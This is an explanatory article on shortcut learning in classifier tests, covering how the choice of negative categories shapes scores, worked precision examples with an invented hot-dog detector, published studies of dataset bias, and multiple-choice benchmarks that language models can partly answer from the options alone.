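# Shortcut learning in classifier tests that leave the negative categories unspecified

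## What a classifier test contains and what counts as a shortcut

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or news articles, into categories. Its developers usually test it by running it on inputs that people have already labelled and counting the right answers. The score can mislead them because of shortcut learning, in which the classifier does well on the test by using a rule that nobody intended and that fails when conditions change. Which rules can produce a high score depends on the test's negatives, the inputs that do not belong to the category of interest. If the negatives cover only a few of the kinds of input the classifier will receive in use, it can score well by using any feature that happens to separate those few from the target category.

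### The parts of a test

An app that logs people's lunches from photographs might have three target categories, the ones its classifier is supposed to recognise: hot dog, pizza and salad. A negative is a test input that does not belong to the target category in question, so a photograph of a pizza is a positive for "pizza" and a negative for "hot dog". Negatives can also come from outside the targets. A non-target category is a known negative category if somebody has named it and put examples of it into the training or test data. Burgers would be one if the developers collected photographs of them and labelled them "burger" or just "other". An unknown category is a non-target category with no examples in the training data, perhaps sushi or a user's cat. A category can be both known to the developers and unknown in this sense, as sushi would be if they put it in the test but kept it out of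 training.

The negative label space is the full range of other categories that inputs might belong to in use, whether or not the test includes them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) discusses almost the same example, a "not-hotdog" detector whose negatives run from steak and rice to cats and dogs, and also mentions a food classifier that receives its users' selfies. In practice, developers narrow the space. The hot-dog detector may only have to handle realistic photographs, not sketches, and a camera that checks for defects on one assembly line photographs only one product. A test can leave out any inputs that the setting really does rule out.

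Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, call the targets "known known classes", the labelled negatives "known unknown classes", and categories the classifier had no information about in training "unknown unknown classes". They separately group categories that have a description or list of attributes but no training examples, because a model can sometimes recognise these from the description alone.

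### Closed-set and open-set tests

In a closed-set test, every input belongs to one of the listed categories. The lunch app would be given only hot dogs, pizzas and salads, and would have to choose among those three. An open-set test also contains none-of-the-above cases, which are inputs that belong to no listed category and that the classifier should reject. The app would then have to tell its targets apart and also detect when none of them applies. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) describes this set-up as K known labels plus one for everything unknown. The app would have four labels, and the fourth would cover inputs as different as sushi, cats and selfies.

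A good closed-set score is no evidence that a model can reject inputs from unknown categories. According to *Managing the unknown* (2023), a model built on the closed-set assumption puts such an input into one of the known categories, often with high confidence. The app labels the cat a hot dog because it has no better answer available. An option to abstain does not by itself make a system open-set. Geng and colleagues point out that classification with a reject option usually still rests on the closed-set assumption. The model abstains on a blurred picture that might be pizza or salad, but nobody has checked what it does with the cat.

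They also define a test's openness as 1 − √(2R/(R + E)), where R is the number of categories in training and E the number in the test. With three categories in both, openness is 0. Adding six more to the test raises E to nine and openness to 1 − √(6/12), or about 0.29. The formula doesn't account for how similar the categories are. Adding six kinds of filled bun gives the same 0.29 as adding six kinds of farm animal, though the buns are surely much harder to tell from a hot dog.

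A semantic shift is a change in which categories occur between training and use, for example when users start photographing sushi. In a covariate shift, the category stays the same but its appearance changes, as when users photograph a hot dog in dim light or send in a cartoon of one. Yang and colleagues explain that in most classification tasks, the model should reject the sushi but still recognise the dimly lit hot dog. Medical imaging can be an exception, because a hospital may want the model to refuse any scan that differs from its training data.

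A test that changes category and appearance together cannot show which one the classifier responded to. One common set-up in the survey uses CIFAR-10 (small pictures of animals and vehicles) as the known data and SVHN (photographed house numbers) as the unknown. A detector could do well on this test using only differences in appearance between the two collections.

### Accuracy, false-positive rate and AUROC

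Most classifiers give each input a number, and developers set a threshold to turn it into a yes or no. Suppose they test only whether the lunch app recognizes hot dogs, using six photographs. The three hot dogs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. A burger scores 0.6, a pizza 0.3 and a salad 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, the app accepts two of the hot dogs and the burger.

Accuracy is the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right, here four out of six, or 67%. The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that it wrongly accepts as the target, here one out of three, or 33%. If the threshold is raised to 0.65, the classifier rejects the burger but still misses one hot dog, so the false-positive rate falls to zero and accuracy rises to five out of six.

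The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, so it does not depend on any one threshold. The three hot dogs and three negatives make nine pairs, and the classifier misorders only one, scoring a hot dog 0.4 and a burger 0.6. The AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

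No single figure captures every kind of error. Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, writes accuracy as the rate at which the classifier accepts positives, weighted by their share of the test, plus the rate at which it rejects negatives, weighted by theirs. Accuracy therefore depends on the proportion of positives in the test. If five photographs in a hundred show hot dogs, an app that rejects every photograph has an accuracy of 95% and a false-positive rate of zero, even though it misses every hot dog.

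AUROC avoids that problem as long as the scores within each group keep the same spread. But it does not indicate where to put the threshold, and two classifiers with the same AUROC can perform differently at the threshold that matters, as Howard, Qi and Silva (2026) warn in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*. Researchers therefore often also report the false-positive rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of the targets. Both measures also depend on which negatives the test contains. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) notes that AUROC comes close to 1 when a large share of the negatives are easy.

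### Rules that pass for the wrong reason

None of these numbers shows how the classifier arrived at its answers. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of a star from pictures of a moon. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were instead of what they looked like.

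From this they build an account of decision rules as nested sets. The widest set holds every possible rule, including useless ones. Inside it are the rules that fit the training data, and some of these merely overfit: they are right on the training pictures and wrong on fresh ones. A smaller set holds the rules that also pass a test drawn from the same source as the training data. Smaller again is the set of rules that keep working under changed conditions, and the intended rule belongs there. A shortcut passes the same-source test and drops out when conditions change. For stars and moons the rules sort themselves like this:

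| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same layout | Shapes moved | Shapes resized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" at any white pixel | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Memorise the training pictures | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Go by location | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Count white pixels (moons are smaller) | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Go by shape | passes | passes | passes | passes |

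The last two columns matter most to someone who builds tests. Moving the shapes exposes the location rule but not pixel counting, and resizing them does the reverse, because a changed test catches only the shortcuts whose cues it changes. The training data don't favor any of the rules, since location, size and shape fit them equally well. The model's design can affect which rule it learns. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns all over an image, could not have taken the location shortcut.

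Animals also use shortcuts. The same paper describes rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. They had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because a rat's retina supports crude colour vision at best. Once the experimenters controlled for odour, this apparent ability disappeared. *Shortcuts*, a popular version of the paper published in The Gradient by three of the same writers, places the story in an Oxford laboratory. The story is better as an illustration than as evidence, because it rests on a personal communication from the early 1990s.

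The better-known case is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. A commission of experts was apparently satisfied. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions whose answers they did not know, and Hans failed. The horse had been reading the questioner's small involuntary movements. "Clever Hans" has since become a name for being right for the wrong reason.

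Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a machine counterpart in PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used set of 9,963 photographs. Two classifiers both recognised its horses with excellent accuracy. The researchers traced which parts of each picture drove the answers. One of the two, built with an older technique called Fisher vectors, was responding mainly to a source tag in the corner, which about a fifth of the horse pictures carried. Cutting the tag out weakened its answer. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The other classifier, a neural network, hardly reacted when the tag went, so a shortcut that is open to a model is not always one that it takes. (The network had a bad habit of its own, with aeroplanes, where it used the padding at the edges of the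 image.)

The source tag is a surface cue, a feature that correlates with a category in the data but isn't part of the category's definition. The tagged Ferrari is a near-miss negative, an example that has the target category's surface cue but doesn't meet its definition.

Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three in use. The first, used by Geirhos and colleagues, identifies shortcuts by failure when the data change. The second identifies them by the lack of a causal link between feature and category, and the third by how easily tiny deliberate changes to the input disrupt the feature. The first is the most practical for testing because a tester can observe the failure. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a version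 of this definition in which the spurious feature carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks during training, but carries no such information in deployment.

Whether a feature is spurious still depends on the task. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, use the example of sorting birds into landbirds and waterbirds. A watery background is spurious if the model should judge the bird, but relevant if it should judge the habitat. They also distinguish correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending time near water, from those introduced by sampling, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. More careful sampling can remove the signature, but to rule out water as a cue, a tester has to seek out pictures of landbirds near water.

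### What the choice of negatives lets through

Suppose all the hot dogs in the lunch app's pictures come from one stadium stand, which serves them in red paper trays, while the pizzas and salads are on white plates. The rule "red tray means hot dog" then finds every hot dog in a closed-set test and makes no false alarms. Adding sushi on white plates makes the test open-set, but the rule still identifies the hot dogs perfectly. It would mislabel a burger in a red tray as a hot dog.

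*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) contains a mathematical example with the same structure. A model must decide whether two points in a network lie on the same loop, exactly half the loop apart. On all the training inputs, checking only whether the points are connected gives the same answers. This is possible only if every negative example is a pair of unconnected points. The training data therefore lacks connected pairs at the wrong distance, which would show that the simpler rule is wrong.

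The gap can be just as wide in a popular benchmark. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a corpus for detecting fake news on which classifiers routinely score above 0.98. The target category is 23,481 fake articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The negatives are 21,417 genuine articles, all from a single newswire, Reuters.

Verma gave one model only the topic label of each article. This is a blind baseline, a simple model denied the information that the task is meant to require. It reached an F1 score of 1.000 because the real and fake articles share no topic labels. F1 combines the share of fakes found with the share of "fake" verdicts that are correct, and its maximum is 1. Removing the topic labels, the agency's name and thousands of duplicate articles lowered the F1 of a text classifier only from 0.9935 to 0.9814, because the newswire's house style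 still distinguished the two groups.

On LIAR, a separate collection of short claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, three models trained on the corpus scored an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57, close to chance. LIAR differs from the corpus in the length and kind of text as well as the source, so the drop cannot be attributed to any single cue. The topic-label result does not have this problem, because a model could get a perfect score from the topic labels without using the text of the articles.

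## Working out what a score leaves untested

The genuine articles in the fake-news corpus all came from Reuters, so a classifier that labels every genuine article from a local newspaper "fake" could get the same score on the corpus as one that never does. On any test, two classifiers that give the same answers get the same score, however much they differ on other inputs.

A rule based on a surface cue will pass if almost none of the tested negatives have the cue. Training usually rewards the same rule, because developers tend to split one collection into training and test data. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a model trained only to tell categories apart can use any feature that reliably separates them in its data, without learning what a typical member of a category looks like.

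A classifier that relies on a shortcut cue starts making mistakes when a negative example contains that cue. For example, one network describes a green, hilly landscape with no animals in it as a herd of grazing sheep. Testing it only on photographs of sheep and photographs of kitchens would not reveal this error, because the test would need a photograph of a hillside without sheep.

### From categories to an error rate

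How much a missing category matters depends on how common it is in use and how often the classifier accepts it. Divide the negatives that the classifier will meet in use into categories. Let wⱼ be the share of those negatives that belong to category j, and fⱼ the share of category j that the classifier wrongly accepts. The overall false-positive rate is

f = Σ wⱼfⱼ = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Developers can measure the rate fⱼ only for categories in the test, and the weights have to come from knowledge of the setting. If a test contains too many pizzas and too few salads, the developers can reweight the results afterwards, provided they recorded a separate rate for each. They can't do this for a category the test leaves out, because they have no rate for it.

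Users often care most about precision, the share of accepted inputs that really are targets. Let p be the share of targets among all inputs and t the rate at which the classifier accepts them. Correctly accepted targets then make up pt of all inputs, and wrongly accepted negatives make up (1 − p)f, so

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

In this invented example, the lunch app's hot-dog detector has learned to accept any photograph that contains a red paper tray and to reject the rest. In use, one photograph in ten shows a hot dog (p = 0.1), and 96% of the hot dogs are in red trays (t = 0.96). The test's negatives are pizzas and salads. In use, these make up 70% of the negatives, and 2% of them are in red trays. The other 30% are burgers, tacos and other snacks that the developers left out of the test, and 60% of those are in red trays.

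Out of 10,000 photographs, 1,000 show hot dogs, and the detector accepts 960 of them. It also accepts 126 of the 6,300 pizzas and salads, which are like the negatives in the test, and 1,620 of the 2,700 other snacks. Its precision is 960/2,706, or about 35%. If all 9,000 negatives were like the tested ones, it would accept 180 of them, and its precision would be 960/1,140, or about 84%.

The developers cannot get the lower figure from their test, because they have no data on the other snacks. They know only that the missing rate lies somewhere between 0 and 100%:

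| Share of untested negatives accepted | Overall false-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.4% | 88% |
| 2% (as for the tested ones) | 2.0% | 84% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 71% |
| 60% (the true rate in the example) | 19.4% | 35% |
| 100% | 31.4% | 25% |

So the test alone shows only that the precision is between about 25% and 88%, and even that range assumes the developers know they left out 30% of the negatives. The 84% figure also assumes that the classifier would handle the untested snacks the way it handles pizzas and salads.

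More photographs of pizza would not help much. The range for f is always as wide as the untested share, here 30 percentage points, and a larger test of the same kind only makes the 2% figure more precise. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together justify applying a score to new inputs: the test data must be independent of the model, randomly sampled from the population in question, and large enough. More pizza photographs increase the sample size, but a test without burgers is still not a random sample of what users photograph.

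The formula also works backwards. To promise a precision of 80%, the developers can allow at most 240 false alarms per 10,000 photographs. Pizzas and salads account for 126 of these, which leaves 114 for the 2,700 other snacks, a rate of about 4%. If the developers draw about 70 photographs at random from the missing snacks and the detector accepts none, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below that limit.

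The problem is worse when the target is rare. If half of all photographs showed hot dogs, the same detector would have a precision of 83%, compared with the 98% expected from the test. A test with equal numbers of positives and negatives can therefore look reassuring even when it includes some burgers.

### Bringing in negatives from elsewhere

The 60% in the example is made up, but Torralba and Efros (2011) measured what happens to real detectors when the negatives change. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, they called the problem "negative set bias". They took six collections of photographs with labelled cars and people. For each collection, they trained a detector on its own positives and negatives, then tested it once with negatives from the same collection and once with the same number of negatives pooled from all six.

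On three of the collections (SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL VOC), average precision, which summarises precision across thresholds, fell by 15% to 22%. For example, the car detector trained on SUN09 went from 67.6 to 53.8. The detectors trained on ImageNet did slightly better with the pooled negatives, which the researchers attributed to the variety of ImageNet's own negatives. Scores on Caltech-101 did not change, probably because its positives were so easy that the detectors scored nearly 100 with either set of negatives.

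These detectors were simple by current standards, so the sizes of the drops are weak evidence about today's models. The pool was also only a stand-in for the world, because its negatives came from five other collections with their own photographic styles. Pictures in an unfamiliar style may be easier for a detector to reject, which would hide part of a drop. Torralba and Efros wrote that for a classifier to look at boats and ignore the water, the negatives have to include rivers, lakes and seas without boats. They saw no easy way to check in general whether a set of negatives is sufficient, since the check would itself need a huge amount of labelled negative data.

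*Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (Wang, 2026) examines 3,288 photographs of diseased grapevines in which annotators had drawn boxes around the signs of six diseases. The detector trained on this data had to find each sign and name the disease. On the test photographs, it misnamed the disease for only 4 of 1,242 signs but missed another 179 signs. Its best category by average precision was mosaic virus, which had the fewest test examples.

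Wang then ran the detector on 5,156 photographs of cassava, maize and tomato plants. None of these plants can have a grape disease, so every box was a false alarm. The detector drew 12,221 boxes, on 72% of the photographs, and labelled 65.7% of them mosaic virus, which accounted for only 4.9% of the boxes in its training data. With a stricter confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector still reported mosaic virus in 1,408 photographs.

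Annotators had mostly drawn the mosaic boxes around whole leaves. The median mosaic box covered 43% of the picture, while the medians for the other diseases ranged from 0.6% to 8%. To test whether this coarse annotation was responsible for the false boxes, Wang changed the training data in several ways, retrained the detector each time and counted the false boxes again, using lower-resolution copies of the photographs.

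| Change to the training data | False mosaic boxes | All false boxes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,379 | 9,176 |
| Mosaic category removed | 0 | 7,056 |
| Mosaic boxes cut to a quarter of their area | 1,805 | 5,971 |
| Botrytis boxes cut to a quarter of their area | about 3,000 | 3,956 |
| Black rot boxes merged into whole-leaf boxes | 3,718 | 7,432 |

Removing the mosaic category eliminated its false boxes, but those for botrytis, a grey mould, rose from 3,537 to 5,350, and those for downy mildew rose from 215 to 1,225. The other five categories together gained 3,259 false boxes, about three fifths as many as mosaic had lost. Someone who tracked only mosaic would have seen its false boxes drop to zero, while the total across all categories fell by only 23%.

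Coarse annotation explains part of the problem, since smaller mosaic boxes cut that category's false alarms by two thirds. But when Wang gave black rot whole-leaf boxes of about the same size as mosaic's, the new detector produced no false black rot boxes. Box size therefore affects the number of false alarms but doesn't determine which category they fall in. Wang also tested whether the detector was reacting to large green regions and found almost no correlation. The cue is still unknown. The detector may assign unfamiliar pictures to the category whose training photographs they most resemble overall, but this has not been tested.

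Wang ran each retraining only once, and removing the mosaic category also shrank the training set by a tenth, so the exact counts are less reliable than the general pattern. The choice of negatives matters too. A camera in a vineyard never photographs cassava, so cassava would have a weight of zero in the formula there. Healthy vines would have a large weight, but the dataset contains almost none. Wang suspects this lack contributes to the total number of false alarms but did not measure its effect.

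### Which cues a network picks up

Several features may separate the targets from the negatives in a test, and it would help to know which of them a network will use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the right label in the training data, and availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. For example, a large background is more available than a small bird in front of it.

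One experiment separated how predictive a feature is from how available it is, using artificial data with a core feature and a shortcut feature. The core feature alone predicted the right label 90% of the time, and the shortcut was never more predictive than that. Amplifying the shortcut made it more available. Even the best possible classifier would give the shortcut some weight, so bias was measured as how far a trained network's reliance on it exceeded that amount. When both features were equally predictive, the networks relied too much on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied mainly on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. Deeper networks had a stronger bias.

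The researchers also derived a rule for a simplified case, a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (units that output zero for negative inputs). The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's availability and μ is the distance it puts between the averages of the two categories, relative to the spread within each. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of about 1.28, and 85% to about 1.04. By this rule, the network becomes more sensitive to a cue that is right 85% of the time than to a defining feature that is right 90% of the time once the cue is about 1.24 times as available. The rule gives only the direction of the bias, not how strongly a real network would rely on the cue.

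Similar effects appeared with pictures. In one experiment, the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the label, and a standard image network, ResNet-18, relied too heavily on the larger shape even when it was less predictive. In another, the network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on birds shown against the other group's usual background fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier. Accuracy recovered somewhat when the researchers shrank the background or removed its colour.

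In the theory of Hermann and colleagues, linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, do not have this bias, and in their experiments such models came close to that. This is not a general reason to trust simple models, because Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found that linear networks also favour shortcuts when most training examples in each class share a cue, as when 95% of the cats are dark and 95% of the dogs are light. The networks learn the features of these large groups faster, and the features keep more influence after training as long as the examples within each group vary. With hardly any variation, group size stops mattering. The proof by Hermann and colleagues assumes very little variation, which may be why the effect does not appear there.

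A model can also rely on a cue for other reasons. Steinmann and colleagues note that models tend to use a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones, and that very large models may memorise the few training examples that contradict the shortcut. A network may also never learn a feature if it can reject all its training negatives without it.

A network may therefore use the tray even though the sausage is a better guide, for example if the tray fills half the picture and the sausage is partly hidden under onions. The most worrying missing negatives are those that share a target's most conspicuous features, and they are worth finding even if those features are far from perfect cues in the training data.

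### Benchmarks that change the cues and keep the categories

Most benchmarks for shortcuts break the link between a known cue and the categories but keep the list of categories the same, so they don't test the effect of leaving the negative categories unspecified. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced two such benchmarks.

In UrbanCars, a classifier has to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a background with another object beside it. In training, 95% of the urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars mostly appear with country backgrounds and objects, such as forest roads and cows. Both cues mismatch the car in only one training picture in 400. In the test, each cue matches the car only half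 the time, so a model that relies on either cue loses accuracy.

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, with the name of a carton factory or a contact person. ImageNet-W adds a similar watermark to every photograph in the validation set. This lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average drop across the models tested was 10.7 percentage points. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, because the original validation pictures of cartons had no watermark. CLIP models, which learn from hundreds of millions or more captioned web images, lost only 4 or 5 points, but they still used the watermark as a cue.

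The title of the paper refers to another of its findings, that many methods for reducing one shortcut increase a model's reliance on others.

ImageNet-W contains near-miss negatives. A network that calls a watermarked goldfish a carton has made the kind of error a tester should look for. The benchmark therefore estimates the formula's fⱼ on harder images for each of the 999 categories other than carton. It gives no fⱼ for anything outside ImageNet's categories, and online shops watermark pictures of many such goods.

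A score on UrbanCars leaves more untested, because every picture shows one of two kinds of car. The rule "tall and boxy means country car" might do well on all eight combinations of vehicle, background and object, since trucks and vans are generally taller than sedans, but it would also label a city bus a country car. With only two categories, a model could even reach "country" by ruling out "urban".

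A benchmark of this kind also requires somebody to have discovered the cue beforehand, whereas adding a new category of real negatives does not. Burgers from the stadium stand would expose the detector's reliance on the red tray, and on the paper napkin or the counter in the background if it was using those too, even if nobody had thought of them. Each method can find something that the other misses. Moving pizzas into red trays would test whether the detector relies on the tray, which burgers on white plates would not.

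### The task as set and the claim made from the score

All of this treats the red-tray rule as a mistake, but that is open to dispute. The developers supplied labelled photographs and asked for a rule that sorts them, and the red-tray rule does. If they wanted the rule to depend on the sausage, nothing in the data indicated it. On this view, the detector has solved the task it was set, and calling its rule a "shortcut" means only that the developers were disappointed with it.

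Much of the literature accepts this objection's premises. Geirhos and colleagues write that the choice of intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". Steinmann and colleagues observe that a model learning to sort birds gets pictures and labels but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird.

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers to see how researchers decide that a correlation is spurious. Only 12 used the textbook criterion, that the correlation is not causal. Far more objected that the correlation fails to generalise (126 papers) or is irrelevant to the task (104). Some objected that it could do harm (80) or that a human would not use it (53), and some papers gave more than one reason. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and usually reflects what a developer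 or user expects.

One of their examples is an ImageNet picture of a person posing with a tench, a freshwater fish, that they have caught. "Angler" and "person" are not among the 1,000 categories, so the only label is "tench", and everything except the fish counts as irrelevant. If the list included "angler" or "person", the person would also be a target.

Appealing to generalisation does not settle the question either, because the papers in the review rarely name the conditions to which a model should generalise. Requiring a model to generalise to all possible conditions would make every correlation spurious, since any correlation fails on some imaginable set of inputs. Similarly, a hot dog detector cannot be required to reject every possible negative, because somebody could always make a silicone hot dog that fools people as well as the detector.

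The objection is right about a test considered in isolation, but people rarely consider one that way. If the developers report that the model separates hot dogs in red trays from pizzas and salads on white plates, a model that uses the red-tray rule does what they claim. If they report that the model finds hot dogs in their users' photographs, their claim covers a population of inputs with its own categories and relative weights. The model's error rate on that population is a matter of fact, whatever anyone intended. A model that relies on a cue and fails on the population named in the claim has therefore failed at the claimed task.

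Freiesleben and Zezulka develop this idea with tools from psychological testing. In the account they adopt, validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test that produced it. A measurement supports an inference only when combined with further assumptions, and anyone who draws the inference has to state those assumptions and give evidence for them.

One consequence of this reply, which some may dislike, is that relying on a cue is not a failure if the cue holds throughout the setting that the claim covers. Bell and Wang mention that the brightness of the night can help to predict the tides, because the moon's phase affects both, even though changing the light would not change the tides. By the same reasoning, the red tray is an acceptable cue at a stand that serves nothing but hot dogs in red trays, as long as the claim covers only that stand.

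The reply also depends on someone having made a definite claim, and often no one has. The review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes a recurring criticism that many benchmarks do not clearly define what they are supposed to measure, so nobody can tell whether they succeed. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, recommends that developers document the concept behind a benchmark, including its scope and boundaries. For a classifier, those boundaries include the negative label space. If the developers have not described it, they cannot settle an argument with a critic who complains that burgers are missing by saying that burgers were out of scope, and the critic cannot show that they were in scope.

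Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend four steps, which suit the invented detector well. First, the developers state the inference they want to draw, for instance that at least 80% of the photographs the app flags in ordinary use show hot dogs. Second, they work out what must be true for this to follow from the test. Here the detector must accept no more than about 4% of the untested snacks, and the estimates of p, t and the weights must be roughly right. Third, they look for evidence by trying the detector on photographs of burgers and tacos. It accepts 60% of them, so the fourth step is either to narrow the claim, perhaps to customers who eat only hot dogs, pizza and salad, or to retrain the detector and test it again.

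## Testing with a fixed list of answers

A multiple-choice question is a small classification test in which a language model has to pick the correct option from a list. The correct option is the positive, and the wrong options written for that question are the only negatives, so a question with four options tests the model against three wrong answers. People mostly ask language models questions without supplying a list, so in use the negative label space is every wrong answer the model could write.

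Suppose a test question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the options are Canberra, Toronto, Nairobi and Lima. A model that answers "Sydney" when it has no list can still get this right, because Canberra is the only Australian city on the list. If Sydney replaces Lima, the same model may well get it wrong.

### Two ways to score without knowing the answer

The model in this example succeeds by elimination. It needs the question and some knowledge of geography, but not the answer. Partial elimination also helps, since ruling out two of four options raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 50%.

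A model can also pick the correct option without using the question if correct options tend to look different from wrong ones. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, give two examples from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with ten options per question. In a question about which cell components bacteria lack, the correct option lists six components and each of the others lists three. In a question about a change in entropy, the correct option is 0 without a unit, and the other nine are in joules per kelvin.

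Fixing one of these problems may not fix the other. Writing "0 J/K" removes the cue in the entropy question, but a model could still rule out values that make no physical sense. Adding Sydney to the list of capitals makes elimination harder, but would not help if the correct option were always the longest.

### A classifier that sees only the options

Chandak and colleagues write A for the set of all correct answers to a question Q. A model that generates an answer is given only Q, and its response is correct if it belongs to A. This is hard to check automatically because A usually contains many wordings of the same point. Multiple choice avoids this difficulty by giving the model Q, one correct answer a from A, and several wrong answers w₁, w₂, …, and accepting only a. The model then only has to distinguish a from the wrong answers, which it can do using any feature that a has and they lack.

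Separating the correct answer from the others on a list is also easier than checking a single answer. Anyone who can check a single answer can find the correct one on a list by checking each in turn. But someone who can only pick the best option relies on a guarantee that one of them is correct, and cannot judge an answer given on its own.

The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. This tested how well correct and incorrect options can be told apart in practice. If a benchmark had its own training set, they used that. Otherwise, they trained the model on half of the test and scored it on the other half.

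| Benchmark | Chance | Options-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag (how a short scene continues) | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag (cleaned subset of HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% |

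On MMMU-Pro, the classifier received neither the question nor the image. TruthfulQA v2 was made to fix a shortcut in the original, which had several wrong options per question, so a model could often find the correct answer by picking the odd one out. The new version prevents this by having only one wrong option, but the two options still differ enough for the classifier to score 83%.

GoldenSwag is another repair that passed one check but failed a stronger one. It consists of HellaSwag questions selected because they were harder for models to answer from the options alone. A model that is only prompted with the options scores lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier scores higher. Training also makes a large difference on MMLU-Pro, where Qwen3-4B gets 23% from the options without training and 41% with it. A low score from one options-only model is therefore weak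 evidence that a benchmark has no cues, because a better classifier might find some.

### Models that can read the question

The classifier's score measures a property of the benchmark, not what a language model does when it has both the question and the options. Several studies suggest that models rely on the options less than the table might lead readers to think.

Models can exploit the options without special training. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), models that received only the options and a few worked examples did better in 11 of 12 cases than always giving the most common answer would. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested whether this ability explains models' scores when they also see the question. They searched six commonsense benchmarks for pairs of questions that could share the same two options, such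 as "the sun" and "the rain", with a different option correct for each question. A model that ignores the question and always prefers the same option gets exactly one question in each pair right.

They ranked twelve models on the original questions and on 820 questions of this kind. The two rankings were almost the same, with a Kendall's τ of about 0.9, where 1 means identical order. So no model ranked high mainly because of the options. The result is weaker evidence about the scores, because if cues raised every model's score equally, the order would stay the same.

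*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) examines the reasoning that models write before they answer. Given only the answer options from ARC, a set of school science questions, GPT-5 chose correctly 55.7% of the time. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes relied on a shallow cue, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled facts, rejected false statements or tried to reconstruct the missing question. When they guessed at the question, their guess matched the real one 83% of the time if they then chose the correct option and 9% of the time if they chose a wrong one. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, though these samples passed three standard checks.

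One of their examples shows how a small edit can remove a cue. A question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. A model shown only the options chose the engine because it was the only item that did not belong in a kitchen. When a gas stove replaced the engine as the correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

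If a model can infer the question from the options, answering correctly from the options alone is weaker evidence that it relied on cues. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) therefore counted a question as having a shortcut only if models answered it correctly from the options alone and guessed the question wrongly. On TruthfulQA, this lowered the share of suspect questions from 83% to 6%. Removing all such questions from twelve benchmarks did not change the ranking of ten models.

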